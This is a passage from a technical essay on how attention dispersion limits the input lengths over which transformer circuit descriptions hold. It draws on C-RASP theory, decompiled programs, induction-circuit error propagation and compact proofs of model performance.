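Normalisation slows this decline. If each token's contribution points in its own direction, the average of s contributions has a length proportional to 1/√s. Normalisation rescales this average to a fixed length, so the margin falls as 1/√s instead of 1/s. In the example, the margin for 20 tokens would be 3.2, and the absent tokens would get 86% of the probability.

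In experiments with a vocabulary of nine tokens, Zsámboki and colleagues found that models with some form of normalisation after attention could generalise from lists of up to three tokens. Such models also did better on longer inputs at finding a maximum and predicting nested brackets. Normalising both before and after each block helped on one of two other formal languages but made little difference on the other. The benefit for the maximum task agrees with the small but consistent gain that Li and colleagues measured.

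### What a missed target means for a circuit description

Developers have used several of these methods in released models. Anson and colleagues list the 2023 Qwen report and Meta's 2025 Llama 4 announcement among the sources for log-length scaling. DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA) uses token-level top-k selection, and Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as highly effective only in large models. A newer model in the same family may use a different design, so anyone estimating how far a description of attention extends has to check the particular model.

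To account for log-length scaling, the estimate only needs score gaps that include the multiplier for the input's length. If the temperature depends on the query or on the other weights, that multiplier must be measured on long inputs.

Top-k selection fails when k other tokens or blocks outrank the target, because the target's weight then drops to exactly zero. Under softmax, the target loses weight gradually and always keeps a little, so later layers may still be able to amplify its contribution. If top-k selection with k = 100 dropped the target in the 404-token lookup, the head's output would be about 4, and changing the target's value of 10 to test the circuit would not affect that output. When several heads share one selection, they all lose the target at once.

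The relevant measurement is therefore how the target ranks in the selection scores as the input grows. Keeping 64 blocks of 64 tokens retains a quarter of a 16,000-token input but only 0.4% of a million-token input. A target block that ranks 50th out of 250 on the shorter input would have to rank in the top 64 out of more than 15,000 on the longer one to be kept.

This failure may not appear in tests on short inputs. If a model keeps 2,048 tokens, selection removes nothing from an input of 512 tokens, and the head behaves exactly as it would with full softmax attention.

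## When does a program that fits short inputs also fit longer ones?

Many programs can agree on every short input and still give different answers on longer ones. We therefore cannot predict a model's behaviour on long inputs from tests on short ones without some reason to prefer one of these programs. One possible reason is simplicity. If training favours simple programs, a model that has learned a task on short inputs may well run the same simple program on long ones.

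In 2024, Zhou and colleagues turned this idea into the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a simple program in RASP-L. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts how programs use positions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved part of the conjecture, but for an idealised kind of training and a modified form of attention.

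### Which tasks have such a program?

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task lies outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues therefore used C-RASP, a counting dialect with exact rules. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. Conditions can also refer to nearby positions, such as "one place back", or to positions that recur regularly, such as every third one. One of their programs checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab":

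1. At each position, count the a's exactly one place back, which gives 0 or 1.
2. Mark the position if it holds a b and the count is 1.
3. Count the marks so far.
4. Accept the string if there is at least one mark by the last position.

In the string bbab, only the last position gets a mark, and the program accepts.

C-RASP can also express majority, nested brackets of a single type, and versions of the induction head. It cannot express parity or the simple memory task of deciding whether the most recent symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b.

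The theory also rules out copying arbitrary strings, because later tokens receive too little information about the first half of the input. Under the limits on positions, the tokens in the first half fall into a fixed number of groups, and a group affects a later token only through the number of its members and the sum of their values. If the first half has N tokens, these counts and sums take a number of bits proportional to log N. Copying N random bits requires all N, so it fails when N is large enough. The same argument rules out adding long numbers, because adding zero to a number copies it.

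### The logarithm in the attention formula

In the theory of Huang, Yang and colleagues, a head's output at position i of an input x is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{\log|x|\,\cdot\, s_{ij}}\;\mathbf{v}_j}{\sum_{j\le i} e^{\log|x|\,\cdot\, s_{ij}}}$$

where |x| is the number of tokens in the input, $s_{ij}$ is the score of token j for the query at position i, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value of token j. Standard attention lacks the factor log|x|. It is the same scaling that Chiang and Cholak used, so a lead of more than 1 is enough for a target to keep its weight on long inputs.

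In the 404-token lookup, for example, the factor is 6, which raises the gap to the nearest competitor from 5 to 30. The output would then be within a billionth of 10, instead of 6.99. The theory thus removes much of dispersion by assumption. Huang, Yang and colleagues include the factor because earlier work had found it necessary for representing functions that depend on only a few tokens. Izzo and colleagues give a similar reason. Without the factor, if weights are limited and precision is unlimited, the influence of nearby tokens would always fade to zero, and the theory would exclude induction heads, which real transformers learn.

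The theory also doesn't account for the shrinking margins that make exact counts hard to read. It rounds attention scores and their exponentials but otherwise allows unlimited precision, and its MLPs may contain perfect step functions. A step at exactly zero can detect a margin of 1/n at any length, whereas the trained MLP in the depth-four bracket program might switch slightly past zero and miss a margin that small.

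### What the theorem guarantees

A transformer with learned position codes needs more position vectors to accept longer inputs, which strictly makes it a different model. This makes it difficult to state claims about all lengths. Huang, Yang and colleagues therefore define a limit transformer, which describes a whole series of such models at once. It has no maximum input length, stores its parameters with a fixed number of bits, and can add to each attention score a term that depends on the two positions. They also require that its position vectors repeat after a fixed number of places, and that the extra term depends only on the distance between the positions and is zero beyond some distance.

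Their idealised training procedure works as follows:

1. For each n, consider the transformers with room for n tokens.
2. Keep those that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens.
3. Among these, choose one whose complexity is as low as possible, or nearly so. Complexity here combines the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention between positions.

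If a single limit transformer of this kind solves the task at every length, the theorem guarantees a length N₀ beyond which every transformer the procedure chooses is correct on all inputs it can take. These include inputs twice as long as any it was fitted to. Huang, Yang and colleagues also prove that limit transformers can run every C-RASP program, so the guarantee covers all C-RASP tasks.

The proof uses the fact that if complexity stays below some limit, the parameters can take only finitely many values, so the chosen transformers can run only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

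Real training doesn't check every input up to some length or explicitly minimise this measure of complexity. Standard training also doesn't penalise attention between positions that never appeared together, although Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting values keep such attention weak in wide models. The theorem covers models with learned absolute position codes or none, but not rotary codes, and it doesn't specify how large N₀ is.

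### How well does C-RASP predict training results?

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, with lengths of up to 50, and tested them on lengths of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Models generalised to the longer inputs on all 13 languages with programs and on none of the other four. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. Copying, for example, was easy when no token occurred twice but hard when tokens could repeat. For models without position codes, the right predictor of generalisation was whether a program without positional conditions existed.

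This is impressive for a theory that idealises so much, because transformers can in principle solve all 25 tasks. But the researchers chose each model's settings partly by its performance on inputs of length up to 100, so only lengths from 101 to 150 provide an independent test.

These lengths are also too short to test dispersion well. If a target has 99% of the attention weight at 50 tokens and the score gaps stay the same, it still has 97% at 150. Theories with and without dispersion would therefore make almost the same predictions. The experiments mainly show that C-RASP identifies tasks for which training finds a general rule, not how far a particular model can apply that rule.

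*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the C-RASP framework to pretrained models to explain results such as transformers' persistent errors on the memory task. Izzo and colleagues describe its experiments on copying and retrieval as evidence that the theoretical limits carry over to practice. These predictions come from the task alone and don't require examining the model. They can identify tasks on which longer inputs are likely to cause problems, but not the length at which a given head will fail.

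### How proofs obtain a large enough gap

The factor log|x| is enough if the target's lead stays fixed as the input grows. In many theoretical constructions the lead shrinks, so softmax needs a larger factor to imitate hard attention. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* derives how large that factor must be.

For any one input, a low enough temperature brings a softmax transformer's final output as close as needed to the hard-attention output, because the transformer's other operations are continuous. It is harder to bound the error at every length with the same parameters. Hahn showed earlier that changing one token in an input of length n changes a standard transformer's output by only about 1/n, which rules out such a bound unless some assumption is dropped. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* gets around this with a temperature that depends on length and position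 encodings that grow without limit. It also lists two other options, which are rounding and layer normalisation without its small constant.

The induction head shows how this works when the head must find the *latest* match. Suppose every match has a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0, so that earlier and later matches tie. The proof adds a small bonus of j/(2n) for position j and multiplies the result by 6n:

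$$6n\left(s_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right) = 6n\,s_j + 3j$$

Each place further to the right now adds 3 to the score. This bonus is at most 3n, so it cannot raise a non-match above a match, which starts 6n higher. If the last two matches are adjacent, the later one gets about 95% of the weight. In general, the weights differ from those of hard attention by a total of at most 4e⁻³, or about 0.2. If the values are 0 and 1, an MLP can round outputs of at most ¼ to 0 and outputs of at least ¾ to 1, so the errors do not build up from layer to layer.

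At 1,000 tokens, this multiplies the original scores by 6,000. The widest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma was about 33, so trained heads are unlikely to find the latest match this way. The example also shows why a factor of log|x| is not enough for the memory task above. Finding the most recent symbol requires breaking ties by position over any distance. This construction needs a factor of n to do that, and n grows much faster than log n.

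For hard-attention transformers in general, the required factor depends on the smallest gap between the top score and the next distinct one. If that gap is γ(n) at length n, a factor of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(n)}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma(n)}$$

is enough, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest entry in any input vector (or 1, if that is larger).

| Hard-attention transformer | Gap | Growth of the factor | At 1,000 tokens |
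|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lead at every length | constant | log n | 7 |
| One construction for the memory task | 1/n | n log n | 6,900 |
| Several induction steps in a row | 1/n² | n² log n | 6.9 million |
| Any program in S-RASP, a dialect for transforming strings | 1/n³ | n³ log n | 6.9 billion |

The last column leaves out constants, which can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, describes a version with a fixed maximum length N that enlarges the queries until the gap is log 8N. This limits the competitors' combined weight to an eighth of the target's. The gap is 9.0 for a maximum of 1,000 tokens and 15.9 for a million. In all these proofs, as in Tracr, whoever builds the transformer sets the gap, and training may not produce a similar one.

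### How long must the short inputs be?

Izzo and colleagues give an explicit length for limit transformers with one layer. Let f and g be two of them. One can think of f as the trained model and g as the program that describes it. Suppose that their outputs differ by at most ε on every input of up to N tokens. Theorem 4.1 states that they then differ by at most a constant times ε on every input of any length, for some N of the order of the larger of two terms:

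$$2^{p/\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta^7\left(\frac{L\,\tau\,|\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the precision: numbers of size 2⁻ᵖ or less round to zero.
- γ is the smallest non-zero gap between two scores that either transformer can produce from the same query, before the factor log|x|.
- L measures how large the transformers' weights and vectors are, and so how strongly a change in the input can affect the output.
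- Δ is the number of places after which the position codes repeat.
- |Σ| is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary.
- τ is the greatest distance at which the extra positional term can affect a score.

The first term is the length from which rounding turns softmax into exact hard attention, as an earlier section explained. With p = 8 and a margin of 1, that happens at 256 tokens. A margin of 0.5 raises the length to 65,536 tokens, and a margin of 0.25 to 4.3 billion. (Here p = 8 means that numbers up to 1/256 round to zero. An 8-bit floating-point format can store smaller numbers than that, so its threshold is higher.)

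The second term comes from an argument that replaces a long input with a short one. Once attention is hard, a head's output depends only on the mix of tokens that share the top score. Suppose that a million-token input x gives the top score to 300,000 a's and 700,000 b's. An input z with three a's and seven b's in the top group has the same mix, so f gives nearly the same output for x as for z. The same must hold for g, whose top group may contain different tokens. If one short z works for both, then

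$$f(x) \approx f(z) \approx g(z) \approx g(x)$$

The middle step holds because f and g agree on short inputs. The proof constructs a suitable z for every x, and N is the length needed to reproduce the mixes closely enough for both transformers at once.

The replacement also works for a lookup under hard attention, because the target is the entire top group in both inputs. It fails with plain softmax and a fixed score gap. A single target among a million tokens is a millionth of the input, and any token in a short input makes up a much larger share. This is why agreement at four tokens gave no information about the lookup head's output at 404.

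The second term is far too large to be a practical guide. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64, and doubling Δ multiplies it by 128. If the hidden constant and L, Δ and τ were all 1, the bound for an error of 0.1 would be about 73,000 tokens for a vocabulary of three and about 10³⁰ for one of 50,000. These are upper bounds, and much shorter inputs may be enough. Izzo and colleagues also note that attention may become hard well before 2^(p/γ), and they leave open whether the margins matter in practice or only in the proof.

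Their experiments support the general pattern. They trained one-layer transformers on two averaging tasks, one of which was to average the tokens at regularly spaced positions. The error levelled off as test inputs grew, and the plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer. But these tasks are easy for softmax. If the head has to select every fifth token and those tokens score 5 above the rest, the unwanted tokens receive 2.6% of the weight at any length, because the number of targets grows with the number of competitors.

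Long and short inputs must also resemble each other. When bounding average rather than worst-case error, Izzo and colleagues assume that the same random process produces inputs of every length. Without some such assumption, no bound is possible, because all inputs beyond some length might consist of tokens that never occur in shorter ones.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length N₀ for all of C-RASP. A finite-precision fragment of C-RASP does have computable bounds, but they grow exponentially, and this provably cannot be improved. The paper obtains polynomial bounds by measuring strings in a compressed form that abbreviates repeated blocks, so a short compressed string can still stand for a very long input.

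### Extracting programs from trained models

If generalising models run short programs, we should be able to find those programs in their weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, whose bracket program appeared earlier, tested this on small GPT-2-style models, using essentially the same training and test lengths as in the C-RASP experiments. For each task they tried many model sizes and kept the model that generalised best and a few others.

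Their method, decompilation, first rewrites the whole model as a program in D-RASP. The program starts with one variable for the token at each position and one for the position itself. A first-layer head compares a query with a key, and both contain token and position information, so the head's score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Later layers read the results of earlier ones, and every path through the model gets its own variable. The translation is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, but the program becomes very long because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent token, a one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

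The second stage simplifies the program:

1. Trainable gates switch off lines and inputs. Training the gates rewards short programs and penalises differences from the original model's predictions.
2. Simple operations from a library replace the MLPs where this preserves the predictions. Otherwise, the researchers inspect how an MLP responds to sample inputs.
3. Simple matrices, such as one for "the key equals the query", replace the learned ones in the same way.

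Both programs for the most frequent token shrink to the same three lines.

The researchers judge a program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which its top prediction matches the model's at every position that counted in training. They treat decompilation as successful if a program reaches at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, and they keep the shortest program that does.

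| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is direct evidence that many generalising models run short, readable programs. The five failures among the languages are harder to interpret. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, because the model did not work with linear layer normalisation. That failure probably reflects a limitation of the method, since it seems unlikely that depth 3 alone lacks a short program.

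### A program that copies

One of the clearest results is the program for copying a string in which no token occurs twice. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues obtained it automatically, and every operation in it comes from the library. Here it has to copy the string 7, 3, 9 and has already written 7 and 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
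| Preceding token | – | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 |

The first attention step stores the token one place back, which gives the last row of the table. The second step looks for a position whose preceding token equals the current token. The current token is 3, and only position 4 has a 3 before it, so the program retrieves the 9. A scaled identity matrix then turns the retrieved token directly into an output score. A special rule makes the separator retrieve the first item, and a fixed bias towards the end-of-string token stops the program when nothing is left to copy. The two attention steps form the induction head from the first section, which theorists had already proposed as the way transformers copy such strings.

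D-RASP keeps ordinary softmax, without the factor log|x|, so its programs include dispersion and we can work out how this one would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the match scores 8 above every other token, the output matrix multiplies the retrieved weights by 20, and the end-of-string bias is 5. The right item outscores every other item at any input length, but its output score must also exceed the bias, which requires more than 25% of the attention. Its share falls below that at about 8,900 tokens, and the program then stops copying too early, whereas a version with hard attention would keep copying.

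Two other limits apply first in the model studied. The program's first step depends on position codes, which the model has only up to its maximum length. The vocabulary also limits the length of a string without repeats, so an input of 8,900 tokens, made up of the string and its copy, would need about 4,450 different items. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes extensions of the idealised theory in which the vocabulary can grow with the input.

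The extracted sorting program might stop early for a similar reason. Its head attends most to the smallest number above the current one. If there is no larger number, attention spreads over the list, and an MLP turns the diffuse result into a stop signal. Dispersion on a long list could produce the same signal before all the numbers are written.

By contrast, the program for strings made of some a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's uses no attention, because the current symbol alone determines which symbols may follow. It therefore has no attention weights to disperse.

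### What a match up to 150 tokens leaves open

Keeping softmax in the program does not guarantee that the program disperses at the same length as the model. Replacing a learned matrix with a clean one changes the score gaps, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues checked these replacements only on inputs of up to 150 tokens. Suppose that the learned matrix gives the target a gap of 7 and its replacement a gap of 10:

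| Tokens | Target's weight, gap of 7 | Target's weight, gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 69% |

Both versions would probably lead to the same prediction at 150 tokens, but at 10,000 a readout that needs 25% would fail in the model and succeed in the program. A clean matrix also gives all non-matching tokens the same score, whereas the learned one may score some of them higher, and the extra attention they get can add up on long inputs. Pruning carries a similar risk, because a head with no noticeable effect at 150 tokens is still in the model and may behave differently at 10,000.

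The 90% criterion allows further differences, and because it pools inputs of all lengths up to 150, the mismatches could be concentrated among the longest ones. It is also strict for long outputs, because one wrong position makes the whole output a mismatch. If a program matches 90% of outputs with 100 positions and its errors are independent, it disagrees with the model at about one position in 950. At the same error rate, it would match only 35% of outputs with 1,000 positions.

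The range of lengths also affects the link between generalisation and decompilation. The program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so it must reproduce any errors a non-generalising model makes beyond 50. A short program may be unable to do that even if it describes the model well on short inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore repeated the process using only training lengths. Some of the non-generalising models then yielded a program, but others still did not. The new programs might not match the models on longer inputs, and the researchers point out that these programs could not explain why generalisation fails.

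According to the study, a short, readable program can fit a trained model at every training length even when the model does not generalise to longer inputs. Finding such a program is therefore evidence about longer inputs only if something else connects the model's behaviour on them to its behaviour at training lengths, such as a separate test at greater lengths.

Few studies have tried to predict behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals, and inputs can be new in ways other than length. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the 2025 study that found hidden shortcuts in bracket models, examined which rule a model follows on unfamiliar strings, but not the length at which a rule stops working. The decompilation study covers greater lengths, but its programs were fitted to the model's behaviour at those lengths, so their success there does not test prediction.

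Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program. They find it plausible that one contains small programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. In ordinary text, however, the current token has often occurred many times before. The copying program would then match all of those occurrences and average over the tokens that followed them. It works as a clean lookup only when tokens don't repeat, and longer texts are likely to contain more repeats.

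## How can the length range of a circuit description be worked out?

A circuit can fail on inputs too short to make any of its heads fail alone, because later heads depend on the output of earlier ones. To find the range of lengths over which a circuit description holds, we therefore need to know how errors pass from one head to the next. The induction circuit is a convenient example because it has only two heads in sequence.

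### Errors in an induction circuit

Suppose token A appeared once before, followed by B, and A is now the last token. The previous-token head marks B with its predecessor, A, and the induction head uses that mark to find B.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The temperature is 1, and the previous-token head gives the right token a score 10 above every other token. If the marks are perfect, the induction head gives B a score 12 above every other token. B is near the end of the text, so both heads have about n tokens in view. The calculation has three steps:

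1. The formula for a single score gap gives the first head's weight on the right token:

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-10}}$$

2. B's mark is a weighted average of information about all the tokens in view, and A's share of it is $a_1$. If the induction head's score is proportional to A's share, its gap shrinks from 12 to $12a_1$.

3. The same formula with this smaller gap gives the second head's weight on B:

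$$a_2 = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-12a_1}}$$

At 10,000 tokens, for instance, the first head's weight is 0.69, which reduces the second gap to 8.25. Each competitor then has 0.00026 times B's weight. The 9,999 competitors together have 2.6 times B's weight, so B's weight is 1/3.6, or 0.28.

| Tokens | First head's weight | Second head's gap | Second head's weight | Second head's weight if marks were perfect |
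|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 0.00009 | 0.62 |

The first head keeps at least half its weight on the right token up to about 22,000 tokens. With perfect marks, the second head would do so up to about 163,000. When the two heads run in sequence, the second head's weight on the right token falls to one half at 7,600 tokens.

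The decline is this steep because the first head's error appears in an exponent. If the first head loses a share ε of its weight, the second gap shrinks by 12ε, and every competitor's weight relative to B grows by a factor of $e^{12\varepsilon}$. This factor is 1.7 for a loss of 4% at 1,000 tokens, 42 for a loss of 31% at 10,000 tokens, and about 19,000 for a loss of 82% at 100,000 tokens.

### What the illustration leaves out

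B's position matters as well as the length of the text. With a causal mask, B's mark depends only on tokens up to B. If B is the 1,000th token in a text of 100,000, the first head attends over only 1,000 tokens when it forms B's mark. The second gap is then 11.5, and B gets a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.00009.

The example also understates the first head's weight if that head attends mainly to nearby tokens, because the weight lost to neighbouring tokens need not grow with length. If position codes keep the scores of distant tokens far enough below the target's, the first head could keep a weight of 0.96 at any length, and the second head's weight at 100,000 tokens would again be 0.49.

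On the other hand, the second head's competitors can score higher in ordinary text than they do in the example. Other tokens may also follow an A, or something similar to A, so their marks match the query too. A single competitor that scores 1 below B limits B's weight to 73%.

The second step also assumes that the rest of each mark, which comes from other tokens, adds the same amount to every score. It ignores layer normalisation, which can change the size of a mark but not its mix.

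### Replacing the invented gaps with measurements

For a real head, we can add up all the competitors as if they were a single token with the score

$$C = \log\sum_{j\neq \text{target}} e^{s_j}$$

If the target has a score of s, its weight is exactly

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-C)}}$$

however the competitors' scores are arranged. Call s − C the target's net lead. A net lead of 2.2 gives the target 90% of the weight, 0 gives it half and −1.1 gives it a quarter.

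A procedure for estimating the range of a circuit description could then have these steps:

1. On realistic inputs of several lengths, measure the target's score and the competitors' combined score in each head.
2. Extrapolate both scores to longer inputs.
3. Work out how the predicted loss of weight in each head changes the scores in later heads.
4. Compare the circuit's predicted output with the readout's margin and with the rounding step of the number format.
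5. Test the predictions at longer lengths that played no part in the fit.

To measure the length range, researchers should use realistic inputs, because neutral filler contains few close competitors, and vary the target's position separately from the total length. They should also record how often the target's weight is too low for the readout, which is more useful than averaging the weight over inputs. A head that gives the target 90% of the weight on half the inputs and 10% on the rest has an average of 50%, which describes neither group. The measurement also requires a definite target, which may not exist if A has occurred many times with different successors.

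If new competitors have the same distribution of scores as the old ones, C can be extrapolated to longer inputs by adding about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. A faster rise suggests that longer texts bring competitors closer in score to the target, and a slower rise suggests that most of the competition is local. The target's score can also change, as it may have in the BlockSearch retriever, whose query vector changed with corpus size. Hayase and Karakida's gap-counting method shows how close the competitors are to the top score, which C does not.

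A trend that looks simple over short lengths may not continue. In the induction example, the second head's net lead is 6.3 at 250 tokens, 5.5 at 500, 4.6 at 1,000 and 3.4 at 2,000. Fitting a straight line to these values against the logarithm of length gives a predicted weight of 0.77 at 10,000 tokens, far above the 0.28 calculated earlier. The first head's net lead follows a straight line on the same scale, so we can get the right weight by extrapolating that lead and then calculating its effect on the second head.

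To carry the error forward, researchers need to know how the second head's scores change as the first head loses weight. They could measure this on short inputs by mixing each mark with an average of other tokens' information, in proportions that imitate a longer text. This would test whether the gap shrinks in proportion to the first head's weight. However, it could miss other heads that write to the same keys, or heads whose contribution is too small to notice on short inputs.

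**Comparing with the readout.** The range depends strongly on how much weight the readout needs. The decompiled copy program in the previous section, for example, needed the right item to have more than 25%. For the induction circuit, different requirements give these ranges:

| Weight the readout needs | Range of the circuit | Range if marks were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,500 tokens | 18,000 tokens |
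| 50% | 7,600 tokens | 163,000 tokens |
| 25% | 10,400 tokens | 488,000 tokens |

The readout's requirement may change with length because other parts of the model contribute to the output scores, so it needs to be measured at several lengths too.

Rounding sets a separate limit. Suppose the target's value is 1 and the model adds the head's output to a residual stream entry that is already 1. Numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart in bf16, so a contribution of 1/256 or less is lost when the sum is stored in that format. The target's contribution becomes that small at about 32,500 tokens, well after a readout that needs 25% has failed. Rounding is not the limiting factor here, but it can be for a head that counts.

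**Testing at longer lengths.** A researcher who fitted the scores at up to 2,000 tokens could predict the head's weights and the model's answers at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, then run the model to check. Accurate predictions would support using the description somewhat beyond 8,000 tokens, but the test would miss a problem that begins later, such as a position code that fails at 50,000. The weights and answers should be checked separately, because other heads may keep the answer correct when the described head fails.

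### Does the description concern a head or a rule?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that people may generalise mechanistic interpretations beyond the evidence for them. They are mainly concerned with inferences from models to the outside world, such as when someone finds a mechanism in a model trained on scientific data and assumes that nature works the same way. They do not discuss input length, but two of their principles apply to it.

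Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. They cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that when researchers disable attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the singing recovers. In both cases, the effect of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the part researchers changed.

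A model could therefore keep giving correct answers after dispersion has disabled the head in a circuit description. The reverse is also possible, because other components may compensate for a disabled head on short inputs, leaving the answers almost unchanged, but fail sooner than the head on long inputs.

The other principle is to test which parts of an explanation stay the same when conditions change. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even though the components implementing them changed. Something similar could happen as inputs get longer. "This head finds the token after the earlier A" might stop being true at 8,000 tokens, while "the model continues with whatever followed A" remains true up to 50,000 because other heads produce the same result. The procedure above estimates a range for the first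 claim. Estimating a range for the second requires testing the model's answers, and explaining why it still holds would require finding the other heads.

### Proofs for models that find a maximum

Extrapolation gives an estimate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to turn a description of a head into a guarantee. They trained one-layer, one-head transformers, with no MLP or layer normalisation, to output the largest of k whole numbers between 0 and 63.

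In these models, the head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the numbers it attends to. Across 151 models trained with k = 4, the score rises by an average of 1.24 when the number increases by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of a number that is smaller by one.

A proof consists of a program that calculates a lower limit on the model's accuracy from its parameters, and a mathematical argument that this limit can never exceed the true accuracy. The simplest program runs the model on every possible input. This is feasible for sequences of four numbers, of which there are about 17 million, but not for much longer sequences.

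A shorter proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which supplies the query) and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is correct on the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also correct on inputs that mix several smaller numbers.

The shortest proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using the head's score gaps directly, as follows:

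1. Pick a largest number and consider all inputs in which every other number is at least some fixed distance below it.
2. Find the smallest score gap between the largest number and any number that far below it.
3. Treat every competitor as if it had this smallest gap, and calculate the least total weight a that the largest number can get, apart from small adjustments for position.
4. Check that this weight is enough to produce the right answer.

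For the last step, let D be the smallest amount by which attending to the largest number favours the right answer over any wrong one. Let W be the most that attending to another number can favour a wrong answer, and let R be the most that position codes and the path around the head can add to a wrong answer. The model is correct on all these inputs if

$$aD > (1-a)W + R$$

The proof counts any input that it cannot guarantee as an error, including those with a second number too close to the largest.

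If all k competitors are 3 below the largest number and each step has the average gap of 1.24, the weight a on the largest number falls from 93% with three competitors to 68% with 19.

The next table shows the average results for k from 4 to 20. For k above 4, the measured accuracy is an estimate from sampled inputs.

| k | Measured accuracy | Guaranteed by checking triples | Guaranteed using score gaps |
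|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For k = 20, checking triples takes less than two minutes, whereas running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. But the guarantees become looser as k grows. With triples, guaranteed accuracy is 4.6 points below measured accuracy at k = 4 and 11 points below it at k = 20. The models remain almost perfect, so most of the decline in guaranteed accuracy comes from the proof's looser bound rather than from model errors.

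These results do not test length generalisation, because each value of k has its own trained models. A model trained on four numbers has position codes for only four places, so it cannot accept 20. For a model that accepts longer inputs, a similar calculation could give a guarantee at each length, including lengths outside the training range.

A model's average accuracy could stay high even though it fails on some long inputs, so a guarantee about the average would still need careful interpretation. In a random input of 1,000 numbers from 0 to 63, each number appears about 16 times. With the average gap of 1.24 per step, the copies of the largest number together get about 71% of the weight, and that share stays the same in longer random inputs. But if the input has a single 63 and 999 copies of 62, the 63 gets only 0.3% of the weight.

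### What limits the proofs

Gross and colleagues found that more accurate descriptions led to tighter guarantees. In some of their proofs, they approximate the head's scores as depending almost entirely on the size of each number. These proofs gave tighter guarantees for models in which the approximation was more accurate. A loose guarantee can therefore show that a description leaves out something important, even if the description sounds right.

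Gross and colleagues' main difficulty was limiting how much small unexplained errors add up. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately and assumed the worst possible combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guaranteed accuracy became trivial. A circuit with several heads in sequence would probably make this worse, because a limit on the first head's error would have to pass through the exponential in the next. The proofs also treat all numbers as exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding to future work.

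They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, has developed a similar idea. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes "heuristic explanations" to overcome the problems of formal proofs, and shares a draft that applies one to the same maximum-finding model. Other researchers have continued to use compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two further papers that use them and describes the method as a way to assess how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is.

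Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply formal guarantees to a different kind of interpretation, in which researchers often study a language model through sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These are simpler networks that imitate part of the model and have features people can label. Ladner and Althoff calculate an upper limit on the error of such an imitation over a whole set of inputs, such as all versions of a sentence with synonyms substituted. Retraining one of these networks for GPT-2 to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%.

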